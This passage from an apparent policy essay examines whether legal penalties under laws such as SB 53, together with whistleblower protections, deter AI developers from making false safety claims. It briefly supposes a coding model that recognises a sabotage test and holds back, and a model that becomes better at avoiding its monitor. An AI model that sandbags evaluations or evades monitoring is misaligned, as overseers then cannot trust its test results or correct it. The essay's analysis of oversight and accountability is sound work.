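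Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, or it would struggle to invite evaluators in. But the dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for working with outsiders during the investigation. Employees who do not know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

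The main evidence for a chilling effect comes from three people with a grievance, and nobody appears to have measured the effect. It is still plausible, especially since OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks in 2024, as Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information. Twenty House Democrats have asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could reduce the fear with little effort by doing what the letter asks and publishing clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

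### Which false claims would survive?

The Hugging Face attack came to light because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If a company's monitor fails a safety test on an internal model and no harm follows, nobody outside the company has a reason to investigate, and the few employees who know may think the problem too minor to report.

Developers also run fairly little risk of punishment for vague claims. A prosecutor can check "96 percent of 500 attempts" against the test logs, but it is much harder to prove that "our monitoring is robust" is false. If only specific claims carry a real legal risk, developers will prefer vague ones, so a regulator should require numbers, dates and model versions.

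Penalties don't deter a developer from making false claims that it believes. If the coding model recognised the sabotage test and held back, the company would report an excellent score in good faith. No employee would know about the mistake, so none could expose it. The threat of larger fines might persuade the company to test more carefully, but it could also discourage the company from looking for problems that it would have to disclose.

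Exposure can also come too late to deter a false claim. A company that expects to build a far more powerful model within a year may care little about a lawsuit that will take five years. If a false claim contributes to a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and the threat of having to pay more than that adds no deterrence. Regulators should therefore punish false safety claims when they find them, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

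### What penalties do for the five conditions

Penalties work best against falsified evidence. Someone who relabels 70 missed attempts as caught knows that the new labels are false, and the original logs may survive. The company would find it very hard to persuade a court that it had reported the result in good faith.

The law does less to ensure that the evidence is complete. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, so a developer could run the monitor's test four times and describe only the best run. That would arguably be misleading, but an investigator would first have to learn that the other runs existed.

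A developer also has some freedom over which system it reports on. SB 53 requires a new report when the developer releases a substantially modified model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial using criteria in its own framework. Two more months of training might not qualify, even if they made the model much better at avoiding the monitor. If only the company's staff use the model, the developer does not have to publish a report.

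Penalties are least effective at making developers draw sound conclusions from their evidence. A company that honestly draws an unsound conclusion from crude sabotage attempts has a good defence if a court finds its reasoning reasonable, and courts are poorly placed to settle disputes among experts.

The ban on misleading statements should help most directly with faithful reporting, since a developer can violate it without saying anything literally false. But courts have not yet decided how broadly the ban applies. If someone challenged Anthropic's August statement about the speed of its research, a court would have to decide whether leaving out the company's private doubts was material, whether the statement concerned catastrophic risk or the company's framework, and whether Anthropic had acted reasonably and in good faith.
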